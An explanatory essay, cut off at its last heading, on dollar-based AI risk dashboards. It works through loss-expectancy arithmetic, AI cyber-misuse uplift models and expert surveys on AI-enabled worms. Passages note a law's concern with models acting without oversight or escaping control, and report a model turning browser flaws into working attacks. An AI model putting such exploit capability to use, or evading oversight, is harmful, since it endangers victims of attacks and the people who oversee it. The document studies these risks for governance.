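# Do dollar-based AI risk dashboards improve or distort governance decisions?

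## What is a dollarised AI risk dashboard, and what is the dispute about it?

A dollarised AI risk dashboard is a regularly updated display that states the risks of AI systems as sums of money, for people who decide on budgets, releases or rules. One line might read "AI assistant leaks customer data: $1.1m a year". The amount is made up, but Kovrr, which sells risk-modelling software, offers simulations of sensitive data leaking through an AI assistant, according to its product page *Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions*.

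A director who reads that line will rank the leak above a $200,000 risk and below a $5m risk. Suppose the security team then asks for a safeguard that costs $400,000 a year and should halve the risk. Half of $1.1m is $550,000, so the safeguard looks worth buying.

The $1.1m is an expected annual loss, meaning the average loss per year across all the outcomes in the model. Many sources, including Kovrr, call this annualised loss expectancy. The director would see the same $1.1m for an 11 per cent yearly chance of one $10m leak, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $110m leak, or eleven $100,000 leaks a year. A company facing the 11 per cent chance would lose nothing in most years and never exactly $1.1m. A $110m leak might bankrupt the company, whereas the finance department can budget for the small leaks as a running cost.

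The director also cannot see where the 11 per cent came from. It may be based on a count of leaks at a thousand similar firms, or two engineers may have agreed on it in a meeting. If the true rate is a third of that, the safeguard saves about $183,000 a year and costs more than twice as much. The line omits any loss that nobody thought to model, and it usually omits customers' own losses, except where they come back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost business.

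The dollar figure often replaces a heat map, or risk matrix, which is a grid that rates risks by likelihood and impact, usually in red, amber and green. On a heat map the leak might be an amber square. That gives a director little help with a $400,000 request, but it doesn't look like a measurement. A dollar figure does, which raises two worries. One is false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Writing $1.1m implies that the writer could distinguish it from $1.3m, when the evidence may only support a range of $200,000 to $6m. The other is anchoring, which means that a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates and decisions towards it. A director who has read $1.1m, and then hears that the figure is very rough, may shift to $1.5m and never seriously consider $6m.

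### Why so much of the figure is judgement

A figure is judgement-laden when another competent person could reasonably have reached a very different one from the same evidence. AI risk figures are judgement-laden mainly because so few losses have been recorded. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask what evidence modellers can use instead. Tests of AI systems show whether a capability exists, but not how often anyone will use it to do damage. Incident records are patchy and often don't show whether the harm would have happened without AI. The remaining source is expert opinion, but experts also struggle to estimate risks when they have no data to calibrate on.

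The workshop was about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but data is also scarce for office assistants. Kovrr concedes that "AI has little loss history to estimate from", though it says its own product avoids this problem by setting the numbers from data instead of estimating them for each scenario. In *Quantifying AI Risk for the Board*, Nakash (2026), a co-founder of the security vendor Reco, also wants inputs "grounded in telemetry rather than judgment". Telemetry here means automatic records of which AI tools a company runs, what they can do and which data they can reach. These records help estimate how bad a leak could be, but not how often assistants leak. Someone still has to choose that rate, or choose the past events from which to infer it, and that choice is a judgement even when it is built into the software.

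Waiting for results won't always settle the dispute. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, modellers of catastrophic AI risk have no such record, and their models are meant to help avoid the events that would create one. Estimates for the customer-data leak will be easier to check because firms do leak data and a record will build up over time, although the tools will keep changing in the meantime.

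### Whose losses, and who reads the figure

People attach the dollar sign to quite different quantities, and some of the argument about dashboards comes from running them together.

In a company that uses AI, the security or risk team produces a dollar figure for the company's own losses, often with a vendor's software, and the board or finance chief reads it. Nakash recommends giving the board a range of annual loss with a confidence level, the few systems that account for most of that loss, and the amount by which the next investment would reduce it. A board-report template from Reco goes further and gives every metric a dollar value. One of its sample lines is "$180K investment, 40x ROI", meaning a return of forty times the outlay. Pages like these show what vendors sell, but they aren't evidence of whether it works.

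Professional bodies want something similar, at least for cyber risk. The US National Association of Corporate Directors' (NACD) *Principle Five* (2026) calls for standardised, quantitative reports that explain cyber risks in business, financial and operational terms. AI is now a routine agenda item for 62 per cent of public company boards, more than double the share in 2023, according to NACD's *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026). NACD's guidance is not wholly independent of those who advocate putting cyber risk in money terms, because one contributor to the handbook founded the FAIR Institute, which promotes the practice. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a widely used method that splits a cyber risk into how often losses occur and how large they are.

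AI developers and outside researchers instead ask how much damage other people would suffer because an AI model exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research group SaferAI, presents nine risk models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each estimates the expected annual economic damage. Comparing the estimates with and without AI gives the uplift, the increase in risk from people having access to an AI system. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes the kind of claim such work aims to make: an X per cent probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. The intended readers include managers at AI companies who decide on releases and policymakers who decide how much harm is too much.

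*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these societal risks from business risks, which are financial, legal and reputational risks to the company itself. The distinction matters for a dashboard because a model could help criminals steal billions from other people while costing its developer very little. A dashboard that showed only the developer's own losses would leave out almost all of that harm.

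Legislatures can also write a dollar threshold into law, as California did in Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers frontier models, which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Large developers assess the risk themselves and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. They also send California's Office of Emergency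 Services summaries of the risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Here the developer produces the assessment, and the state and the public read it. Legislators chose the $1bn threshold rather than estimating it. The guesswork is now in interpreting "foreseeable and material", to which the definition attaches no probability. The New York bill text on the State Senate site has the same $1bn threshold, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that Illinois has a similar framework.

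### The case for money, and the case against

Supporters first argue that dollar figures let a board compare risks. As Nakash puts it, a board cannot trade a "High" in one domain against a "Medium" in another. FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk*, an essay based on a 2026 conference speech, treats executives' choices about AI as economic ones, such as whether to restrict a use, whether to pay for another control, and which investment removes the most risk for its cost. Such choices need a common unit, and directors are used to having one. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity*, a director says of other risks, "You attribute a dollar impact and a likelihood", and complains that cyber risk involves much more guesswork. That complaint is a reason to want a dollar figure for cyber risk, but also to distrust it.

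Another argument for numbers is that people can prove them wrong. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues contrast a forecast that damage will rise "significantly", which is hard to refute, with a forecast that it will rise tenfold. If damage shows no such jump, reviewers know to reopen the model. In their cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts find the exact point on which they disagree. But they also advise against using the report's exact numbers for decisions at this time, so their argument supports only publishing the figures for others to criticise.

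Critics doubt that the numbers have much basis. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the sharpest case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They address the probability of human extinction from AI, not dollar losses, so applying their argument to dashboards takes some care. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, or by deriving it from a model of the world that both sides trust. They argue that neither is available for extinction from AI, which leaves only personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, where the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. They think readers trust such figures anyway because most probabilities that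 people meet in ordinary life do come from a grounded method.

These objections apply less to the $1.1m leak than they might seem to. Companies were leaking customer data long before AI assistants arrived, so there are past cases to reason from, though nobody knows quite how well they fit. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They object to governments restricting what people may do based on a number that nobody can justify to those people. That objection applies much more to regulators relying on estimates of harm to society than to a firm deciding how to spend its own money. But if, as they claim, people over-trust a number because it is a number, they will do so in a boardroom as well as in a ministry. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper raised a related worry about the models themselves,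 that extra detail may give "a false sense of accuracy" where data are sparse.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different readers in mind. An expert with the whole model open can find the 11 per cent, dispute it and see how the total changes, but a director with one line and a few minutes can't. Supporters are right that using money in the model opens its assumptions to challenge, but this applies to the dashboard only to the extent that it shows the assumptions alongside the figure.

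Koessler and colleagues take a position between the two. They want AI companies to set risk thresholds, which are levels of estimated harm, fixed in advance, above which an activity must stop or become safer. Harm is what people ultimately care about, so a threshold stated as harm has a firmer basis in principle than one stated as a test score. Fixing the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk it turns out to be running. But they regard current estimates as highly unreliable, and they note that a company with a limit to stay under has a reason to produce low estimates. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which describe what an AI system can do before extra safeguards become necessary, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates would inform decisions but not determine them alone, although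 they could be given more weight if they become more reliable.

Jackson and colleagues give another reason to treat some uses differently from others. Two models may disagree widely about annual damage but still rank the available safeguards in the same order, and that order may be enough to decide what to buy first. A safety threshold, however, calls for a cautious upper estimate, and the models' totals may well be too low because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong.

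This middle position is sensible, but it depends on the assumption that people can look at a figure and give it only part of the weight. If anchoring is strong, they may base the decision on the number alone, even when it was meant to be one input among several.

### What "improve" and "distort" mean

A dollarised dashboard improves a decision if its users choose better than they would have with the heat map or page of prose it replaces, and distorts the decision if they choose worse. Evidence that dollar figures are inaccurate therefore doesn't show that they distort decisions, since a rough figure may still be more useful than an amber square on a heat map. Likewise, the faults of heat maps don't prove that dollar figures lead to better decisions.

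A board's satisfaction with a report doesn't show that the report improves its decisions. Kovrr's *Communicating AI Risk to the Board* (2025) tells risk managers that, with the right presentation, "the board becomes more confident in approving AI initiatives and investments". No doubt it does, but false precision could raise confidence just as well as good information could. The FAIR Institute essay makes a similar complaint that people often judge risk management in general by the quality of the information it produces rather than the quality of the decisions it enables.

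A good outcome in a single case is also weak evidence. If the company skips the safeguard and has no leak that year, that was the likely result with an 11 per cent risk. A fair test needs many decisions, or a task whose right answer the experimenters already know.

What counts as a better decision also depends on who bears the loss. A company protecting its own money does better when it avoids more loss per dollar spent. But a developer about to release a model, or a regulator setting a risk limit, should also count other people's losses, and a dashboard that helps a company protect itself more cheaply may do nothing to reduce those.

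## How is an AI risk turned into a dollar figure?

Most dollar figures for AI risk come from multiplying the two quantities in FAIR, how often losses occur and how large they are. TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk* gives this multiplication as the method's last stage. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a paper on measuring the return on AI spending, calculates annual loss expectancy the same way. FAIR-AIR, the FAIR Institute's adaptation for generative AI, also works from frequency and magnitude. Nearly all the judgement goes into estimating these two quantities and choosing a probability distribution for each.

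### Estimating how often and how much

The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, publishes a detailed version of FAIR. Under its *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, analysts begin with one specific kind of event. "AI risk" is too vague to count, but a company can count the times its AI assistant shows one customer's records to another. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* lists disclosure of confidential data as one of two likely AI scenarios.

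If the company has a record of such leaks, the analysts can estimate the frequency directly. If not, they can estimate how many times a year something could cause a leak and multiply that by how often the safeguards would fail to stop it. For example, ten risky requests a year and a 2 per cent failure rate give 0.2 leaks a year. The Open Group advises analysts against splitting these estimates further than their data justify, since the smaller parts are often more abstract and no easier to estimate.

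To estimate the cost, analysts add up the six forms of loss in The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*: lost productivity, response costs, replacement of damaged assets, fines and court judgments, lost competitive advantage, and reputational damage. Some of these usually arise only if customers or regulators react, so analysts multiply those losses by the chance of a reaction.

Each estimate is a range that the analysts are 90 per cent confident contains the true value. To test that confidence, they imagine choosing between two $1,000 bets. The first pays if the true value falls inside their range, and the second pays if a spinning wheel stops on black, which covers 90 per cent of the wheel. Analysts who prefer the wheel should widen their range. This test can expose overconfidence, but it can't supply missing evidence. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber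 Loss Events* (2026), which builds on FAIR, points out that even a more flexible version of the method relies on inputs that may be unavailable or hard to check against a company's own data.

### The data leak, worked through

A fuller model of the AI assistant's data leak combines these pieces. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that analysts expect an average of 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years. They expect one leak in 20 to cost less than $0.2m (the 5th percentile) and one in 20 to cost more than $20m (the 95th percentile).

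They also need a shape for the costs between and beyond those two points. The Open Group recommends a lognormal distribution for losses with a "fat tail", where most losses are small but a few are enormous. A cost is lognormal when its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. On a bell curve the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, which is enough to work out the rest:

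- Standard deviation of the logarithm: σ = ln(20 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 1.40
- Median cost of a leak: √(0.2 × 20) = 2, or $2m
- Mean cost of a leak: 2 × e^(σ²/2) = 2 × e^0.98 = 5.3, or $5.3m
- Expected annual loss: 0.2 × $5.3m = $1.1m

The mean is more than twice the median because rare, very expensive leaks pull it up. Leaks that cost more than $20m, the top of the analysts' range, account for about 40 per cent of the $1.1m, although only 5 per cent of leaks are that expensive. The analysts estimated only that percentage, and the lognormal curve determined how costs are distributed above $20m.

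The Open Group doesn't require a particular curve. The analysts could have chosen a PERT distribution, a curve from project planning with a fixed minimum and maximum. With a minimum of $0.2m, a most likely value of $2m and a maximum of $20m, the mean cost is $4.7m and the expected annual loss is $0.9m. The average barely changes, but no single leak can cost more than $20m under this curve.

Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation to see how losses vary from year to year. The simulation draws the uncertain inputs at random many times to produce a distribution of results. For each simulated year, the software draws a number of leaks from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events with a steady average rate. It then draws a cost for each leak and adds up the costs. The chance of a year with no leak is e^−0.2, or 82 per cent, so about 8,200 of 10,000 simulated years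 have no losses. The average annual loss across all 10,000 is about $1.1m.

Sorting the years by cost gives a loss exceedance curve, a graph showing, for each sum of money, the probability that a year's losses exceed it. Some points on the curve for the leak are:

| Sum of money | Chance that a year's losses exceed it |
|---|---|
| $0 | 18% |
| $1m | 13% |
| $10m | 2.6% |
| $20m | 1.0% |
| $50m | 0.2% |

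Some dashboards show the loss in a rare bad year as well as the average annual loss. A sample screen from Kovrr shows an average annual loss of $2.9m and a 1-in-100-year loss of $108.5m, about 37 times as large.

Simulations also add random error. In the leak example, the average would typically be off by about $0.2m with 1,000 simulated years and about $0.02m with 100,000. Simulating more years reduces this error, but not errors caused by wrong inputs.

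### How far the answer moves

A second analyst might accept every estimate except the one for the worst leaks, and raise the 95th percentile from $20m to $80m. Refitting the curve would double the median to $4m and increase the mean to $21m. The expected annual loss would then be $4.2m, four times the original figure. The company can't settle this disagreement from its own records, because at 0.2 leaks a year it would have a leak in the most expensive 5 per cent only about once a century.

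The frequency matters as much. With the original costs, 0.05 leaks a year gives an expected annual loss of about $0.3m, and 0.8 leaks a year gives about $4.3m. A company that had used its assistant for two years without a leak couldn't confidently rule out either rate, because even at 0.8 leaks a year it would have a 20 per cent chance of seeing none in that time.

This range is wide enough to change the decision about the safeguard that costs $400,000 a year and halves the risk. The safeguard pays for itself if the company would otherwise have more than about 0.15 leaks a year, or one every seven years, so it is worth buying at 0.2 leaks a year but not at 0.05.

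Analysts can use the whole range of frequencies in the simulation instead of only 0.2. If they treat 0.05 and 0.8 as the 5th and 95th percentiles of another lognormal curve, the expected annual loss rises to about $1.5m, because the high frequencies add more than the low ones take away. A director who sees only $1.5m can't tell that the analysts' doubt about the frequency raised the figure.

Two companies can also reach 0.2 leaks a year for very different reasons. One may have ten risky requests a year and a single filter that stops 98 per cent of them. If the filter fails, it faces ten leaks a year and an expected annual loss of about $53m. The Open Group has analysts label a low frequency "fragile" when it depends on a single filter like this, and "unstable" when there is no filter but hardly any risky requests. They add the labels because a low number alone may reassure people more than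 it should.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) includes an example that shows some of these problems. It models criminals who corrupt the data behind an automated selection system so that it favours men over women. For illustration, it assumes that there are 1 to 10 attacks a year, most likely five, and that nearly all of them succeed. Each successful attack costs the company about $4,000 in lost productivity and has roughly an 80 per cent chance of leading to fines of about $8,000. After 1,000 simulation runs, the expected annual loss is $55,884.

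The arithmetic is right, since multiplying the averages by hand gives about $56,000. But under The Open Group's rule, a result can't be more precise than its least precise input, and an input of "1 to 10 attacks" doesn't support a result with five significant figures.

Enríquez also reports a worst annual loss of $81,589 at 95 per cent confidence. This is lower than the simulation's 90th percentile, $87,879, because the calculation first discards the lowest and highest tenths of the results. The "95 per cent" figure is therefore only the 86th percentile of the full set. About one simulated year in seven has a larger loss, which a director who saw only the $81,589 would have no reason to suspect.

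### Six steps for estimating harm to society

A company can start from its own accounts and incident records. Researchers who estimate harm to society have no single set of accounts, and they usually want to know how much of the harm AI adds. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues handles this in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their example categories give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is realistic and mostly familiar from past data, and in which AI is likely to make a difference.
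2. Split each scenario into factors. For cyberattacks, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. This relies on past rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews the result.
4. Choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that can stand in for its effect on each factor. The researchers use benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to repeat on new models. Studies of people working with and without AI give fuller evidence but soon go out of date.
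5. Ask experts about uplift. For each factor, the experts consider about five levels of AI ability. If a given task is the hardest that a system can reliably do, what value would the factor take for attackers who have that system? They give a lowest, highest and best estimate and a level of confidence, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them.
6. Aggregate the estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the factors into a distribution of expected annual damage.

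The factors are multiplied together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $0.5m of damage, for a total of $10m a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $27m. The damage nearly triples even though no factor rises by more than half. Errors compound in the same way, so if experts set three of the factors 50 per cent too high, the total would be about 3.4 times the correct figure.

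An attack usually has to get through several stages, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages, an 80 per cent chance at each gives a 33 per cent chance overall, and a 90 per cent chance at each gives 59 per cent.

The fifth step takes the most work. One model can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who know both AI and the relevant field. For their cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues had nine human experts estimate uplift in one scenario, and prompted language models to act as experts and produce estimates on a larger scale.

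The spread of the results means something different here than in the data-leak example. The leak curve takes the inputs as given and shows how losses vary from year to year. The simulation by Murray and colleagues varies the inputs to reflect the experts' doubts and calculates the average damage for each set. A 5 per cent chance of more than $1bn would therefore mean that the experts see a 5 per cent chance of the average being that high, not that one year in 20 will be that bad. Anyone who put both kinds of curve on one dashboard would need to explain the difference, because the curves look identical.

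Murray and colleagues warn that their approach probably understates the total risk where damage has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Their model also leaves out some links between factors. For example, more people would probably attempt attacks if attacks became more likely to succeed, but the model doesn't include this effect.

### Whose losses count

The $1.1m for the data leak leaves out customers' losses because FAIR measures risk from the viewpoint of the "primary stakeholder", the owner of the data or system. Customers and regulators are "secondary stakeholders". The Open Group says analysts must record the effects of their reactions "as losses to the Primary Stakeholder, not the impact to Secondary Stakeholders". In one of its examples, a breach at a payment processor leads to fraud against cardholders. The cardholders' harm affects the processor's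 figure when they sue or when the processor pays to monitor their credit.

Suppose a leak costs each of 100,000 customers $50 in fraud and lost time. That is $5m a leak, or $1m a year at 0.2 leaks a year, nearly as much as the company's own expected loss. A regulator who wanted the full cost to society couldn't just add the two figures, because that would count any compensation twice, once as a cost to the company and once within the customers' original loss. The regulator would also have to subtract fines, because the state gains what the company pays.

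Pricing harm to other people through fines makes the figure depend on enforcement. In Enríquez's example, the total includes the harm to the women who lose out only through fines on the company. Enríquez takes this approach because damage to people's rights is hard to measure, and regulators will have to estimate it anyway when they set penalties. But if the chance of a fine fell from 80 to 8 per cent, the expected annual loss would drop from about $56,000 to about $25,000, and the women would be no better off. The lower figure would be right for a company planning its budget but useless as a measure of discrimination.

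The calculation doesn't have to be done from the company's viewpoint. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines the risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour, without limiting it to the owner's losses. It adds that the same behaviour may harm some groups of users more severely than others, a difference that is lost in a single total. Lebo and Wan, in *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification*, apply FAIR-AIR to the US Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection case against Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools. They argue that quantifying "material harm" could support the dissenting view in the case. The result of any such calculation depends on which people and which harms the analyst includes.

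### Putting a price on deaths and rights

Even a total that includes everyone's financial losses omits other kinds of harm. In their cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can cause psychological and physical harm and even deaths, especially when they hit critical infrastructure. "For simplicity", they focus on economic harm and use dollars throughout. Leaving out deaths could be most misleading in the two of their nine scenarios that involve attacks on infrastructure. They also don't claim that their method works for bias or for AI's effects on jobs.

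One alternative is to put a dollar value on the deaths. Government economists often use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10m to prevent one death on average.

The case for pricing deaths is that anything left out of a dollar total counts as zero. Suppose one safeguard saves a company $1m a year, while another at the same price saves $0.6m a year and prevents one death every 20 years on average. A dashboard that leaves out deaths ranks the first higher. If a life is valued at $10m, the second is worth $1.1m a year and ranks higher. The two are worth the same at $8m a life, so a board that picks the first is in effect valuing a life at less than $8m.

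But the $10m measures what people would pay to reduce a risk to themselves. It doesn't show that they would let a company impose that risk on them for someone else's profit. Poorer people also can't afford to pay as much for safety, so the method puts a lower value on their lives unless economists use one value for everybody. Rights are even harder to price. A company that counts each incident of discrimination as an $8,000 cost may conclude that keeping a biased hiring tool is cheaper than fixing it, which is a choice anti-discrimination law is meant to forbid.

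Lawmakers can also avoid converting casualties into dollars. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, has separate thresholds for casualties and for property damage.

For a choice between safeguards, the $8m switching point seems more useful than leaving the price out or hiding it in the total, because it shows directors what they would have to believe to prefer each option. It doesn't settle how much risk a company may impose on the public. That decision belongs to legislators or regulators, and an analyst who enters a price into a model to settle it is making the decision for them.

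## How reliable are dollar estimates of AI risk?

Hardly anyone has been able to check a dollar estimate of AI risk against what later happened. Researchers can instead compare estimates based on different data, or compare people's answers to the same question asked in different ways. If two estimates of the same loss differ by a factor of ten, at least one is wrong by a factor of three or more, so disagreement limits how accurate the estimates can all be. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, since they may all share the same mistake.

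Most of the detailed comparisons concern harm to society, chiefly from cyberattacks. They also matter for company dashboards, because a company estimating the cost of an attack has few better sources than the same cost surveys.

### What attacks cost today

Estimating how much damage AI adds requires knowing how much damage attackers do without it. In one of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, criminal groups break into small and medium-sized firms through flaws in their public web applications, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The assumed baseline is ten groups that each make 200 attacks a year, with 6.4 per cent of attacks succeeding and each success costing the victim about $0.8m. The total is about $102m a year.

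The $102m baseline is calculated from single best estimates and has no range, but Murray and colleagues do give ranges for the costs of an attack. They estimate the ransom at $165,000, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't, with a range of $50,000 to $400,000. They estimate recovery, including downtime and staff time, at $650,000, with a range of $300,000 to $1.5m. The recovery estimate is based on a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos. A year earlier, Sophos had reported $1.5m for firms of about this size, which would have made the baseline about $213m.

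Ransom payments are the one part of the baseline that can be checked against outside data. If every ransomware criminal earned what the model implies, ransoms worldwide would total about $600m a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the 2024 total at $813m. The two figures are close by the standards of this field, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the $102m. The rest is recovery costs, which outsiders have no records to total.

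Estimates for cybercrime as a whole are less reliable still. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares 27 existing estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some come from security vendors, who have a commercial reason to make the problem look large. GovAI's own estimate scales up surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and adds worldwide spending on cyber defence. It is about $500bn a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100bn to $1tn, and excludes stolen intellectual property and reputational damage.

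Even that narrower range is wide enough to affect whether a given rise in cybercrime would justify more safeguards. Some AI developers treat about $100bn of extra damage as a reason to add them. AI would cause that much damage by increasing cybercrime by 20 per cent if cybercrime costs $500bn, by 10 per cent if it costs $1tn, or by 100 per cent if it costs $100bn. GovAI also warns that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases directly, so the statistics might not show whether a forecast 20 per cent increase had happened.

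### What experts expect AI to add

Murray and colleagues approached 43 human experts and recruited nine, all of whom worked on the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each had to give about 50 estimates, which was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios. For those, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five fictional experts, and one human specialist reviewed the results for implausible values.

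The nine people disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage from an attack, than about the chance that a given step would succeed. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of groups has no fixed upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

The experts' ranges were an uneven guide to how much to trust them. Experts who know their view is unusual might be expected to give wider ranges, so Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their answers from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so at least one expert was almost as sure of outlying answers as of conventional ones. In another odd case, an expert put a risk factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, apparently without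 noticing the baseline.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Such gaps compound when the model multiplies its factors. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more, possibly because the five invented characters were too similar. The humans were less certain about more capable future systems than about existing AI, while the simulated experts showed no such pattern. Nobody knows which group was more accurate. But eight of the nine scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts, who gave lower and more confident estimates than the humans in the only scenario where the researchers could compare them.

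Even these more confident estimates have wide ranges. For criminals using the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' 5th to 95th percentile range was about 4 to 58 for the number of ransomware groups and about $280,000 to $1.8m for the cost of recovery.

Overconfidence can change the direction of a result. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, it appeared to lower expected damage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. On a dashboard, this second effect would look as if AI had reduced the risk.

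Another weakness is the use of test scores to represent an AI system's abilities. One of the two benchmarks, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws. The best agent had found five of them, ranging from easy to hard, but the score conversion assumed it could find the easiest 14. Estimated ransom sizes depend on the other benchmark, a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench, because some of the puzzles involve encryption. Murray and colleagues concede that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

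### Two answers from the same people

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine a narrower danger, the computer worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself. They estimate that the two major worm attacks of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1bn and $10bn respectively. They argue that the hardest part of building such a worm is the "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything.

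The survey asked how much damage worms would do in 2026 if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit in three months, and anyone could download the AI without safeguards. Thirteen superforecasters (people with a record of success in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts answered in mid-2025, though two of the experts took a shorter version. Only four experts replied to a follow-up that winter. With so few experts, adding or removing one could noticeably shift the median.

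| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10bn of damage, with the imagined AI | 41% | 15% |
| Increase in that chance due to the AI | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all worms, without further AI progress | $15bn | $10bn |
| Expected damage from all worms, with the imagined AI | $67bn | $33bn |

Halstead and Righetti also estimated expected damage in a second way. They took the respondents' probability of a $10bn worm without further AI progress and combined it with their own assumption that such a worm would cost $10bn to $100bn. This gave $2.4bn a year for the experts, with a 90 per cent interval of $470m to $12bn, and $990m a year for the superforecasters, with an interval of $110m to $7.8bn.

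The same people's answers imply damage of either $2.4bn or $15bn in one comparison, and either $1bn or $10bn in another. The lower figures cover only the first large worm of the year and the higher ones cover all worms, but that shouldn't explain much of the gap, since the largest attacks ought to cause most of the damage. The higher baselines are about ten times what the record since 2009 suggests, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible.

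The likely cause is how people handle tiny probabilities. The higher figures were calculated from the probability respondents gave for each band of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 35 per cent chance to damage of $100m to $1bn, which can add at most $350m to the expected total. The median chance for $1tn to $10tn was 0.1 per cent. If damage in that band averages $5tn, that answer adds $5bn, half of the $10bn. Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in five thousand, but here the difference changes the estimate by $4bn a year.

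The respondents were more consistent about the relative effect of AI than about dollar amounts. With either method and in either group, they estimated that the imagined AI multiplied the risk by between 3 and 4.5, while their dollar estimates varied by a factor of six or more. Perhaps the ratio was stable because "about three times" sounded right to them.

Halstead and Righetti also built the total from parts, multiplying each type of attacker's ability and willingness to release a worm by the damage it would do. Their own estimates, the experts' and the superforecasters' were usually within a factor of ten of one another. This was partly because only the researchers estimated the damage, and they used the same range of $1bn to $150bn for all three groups. That range understates the uncertainty, since their rough estimates for a worst-case version of the 2017 worms ran from $25bn, for replacing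 computers, to almost $4tn, for letting WannaCry spread for another 13 hours. The three groups also disagreed substantially about which attackers the danger would come from.

The estimates also became outdated quickly. The median respondents expected AI to reach the imagined level of skill around 2030 or shortly after. In April 2026, three months after the survey closed, Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos. An earlier Claude model had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts were too late, and they can't rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos-level model without safeguards would already qualify.

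### What a larger panel can and can't fix

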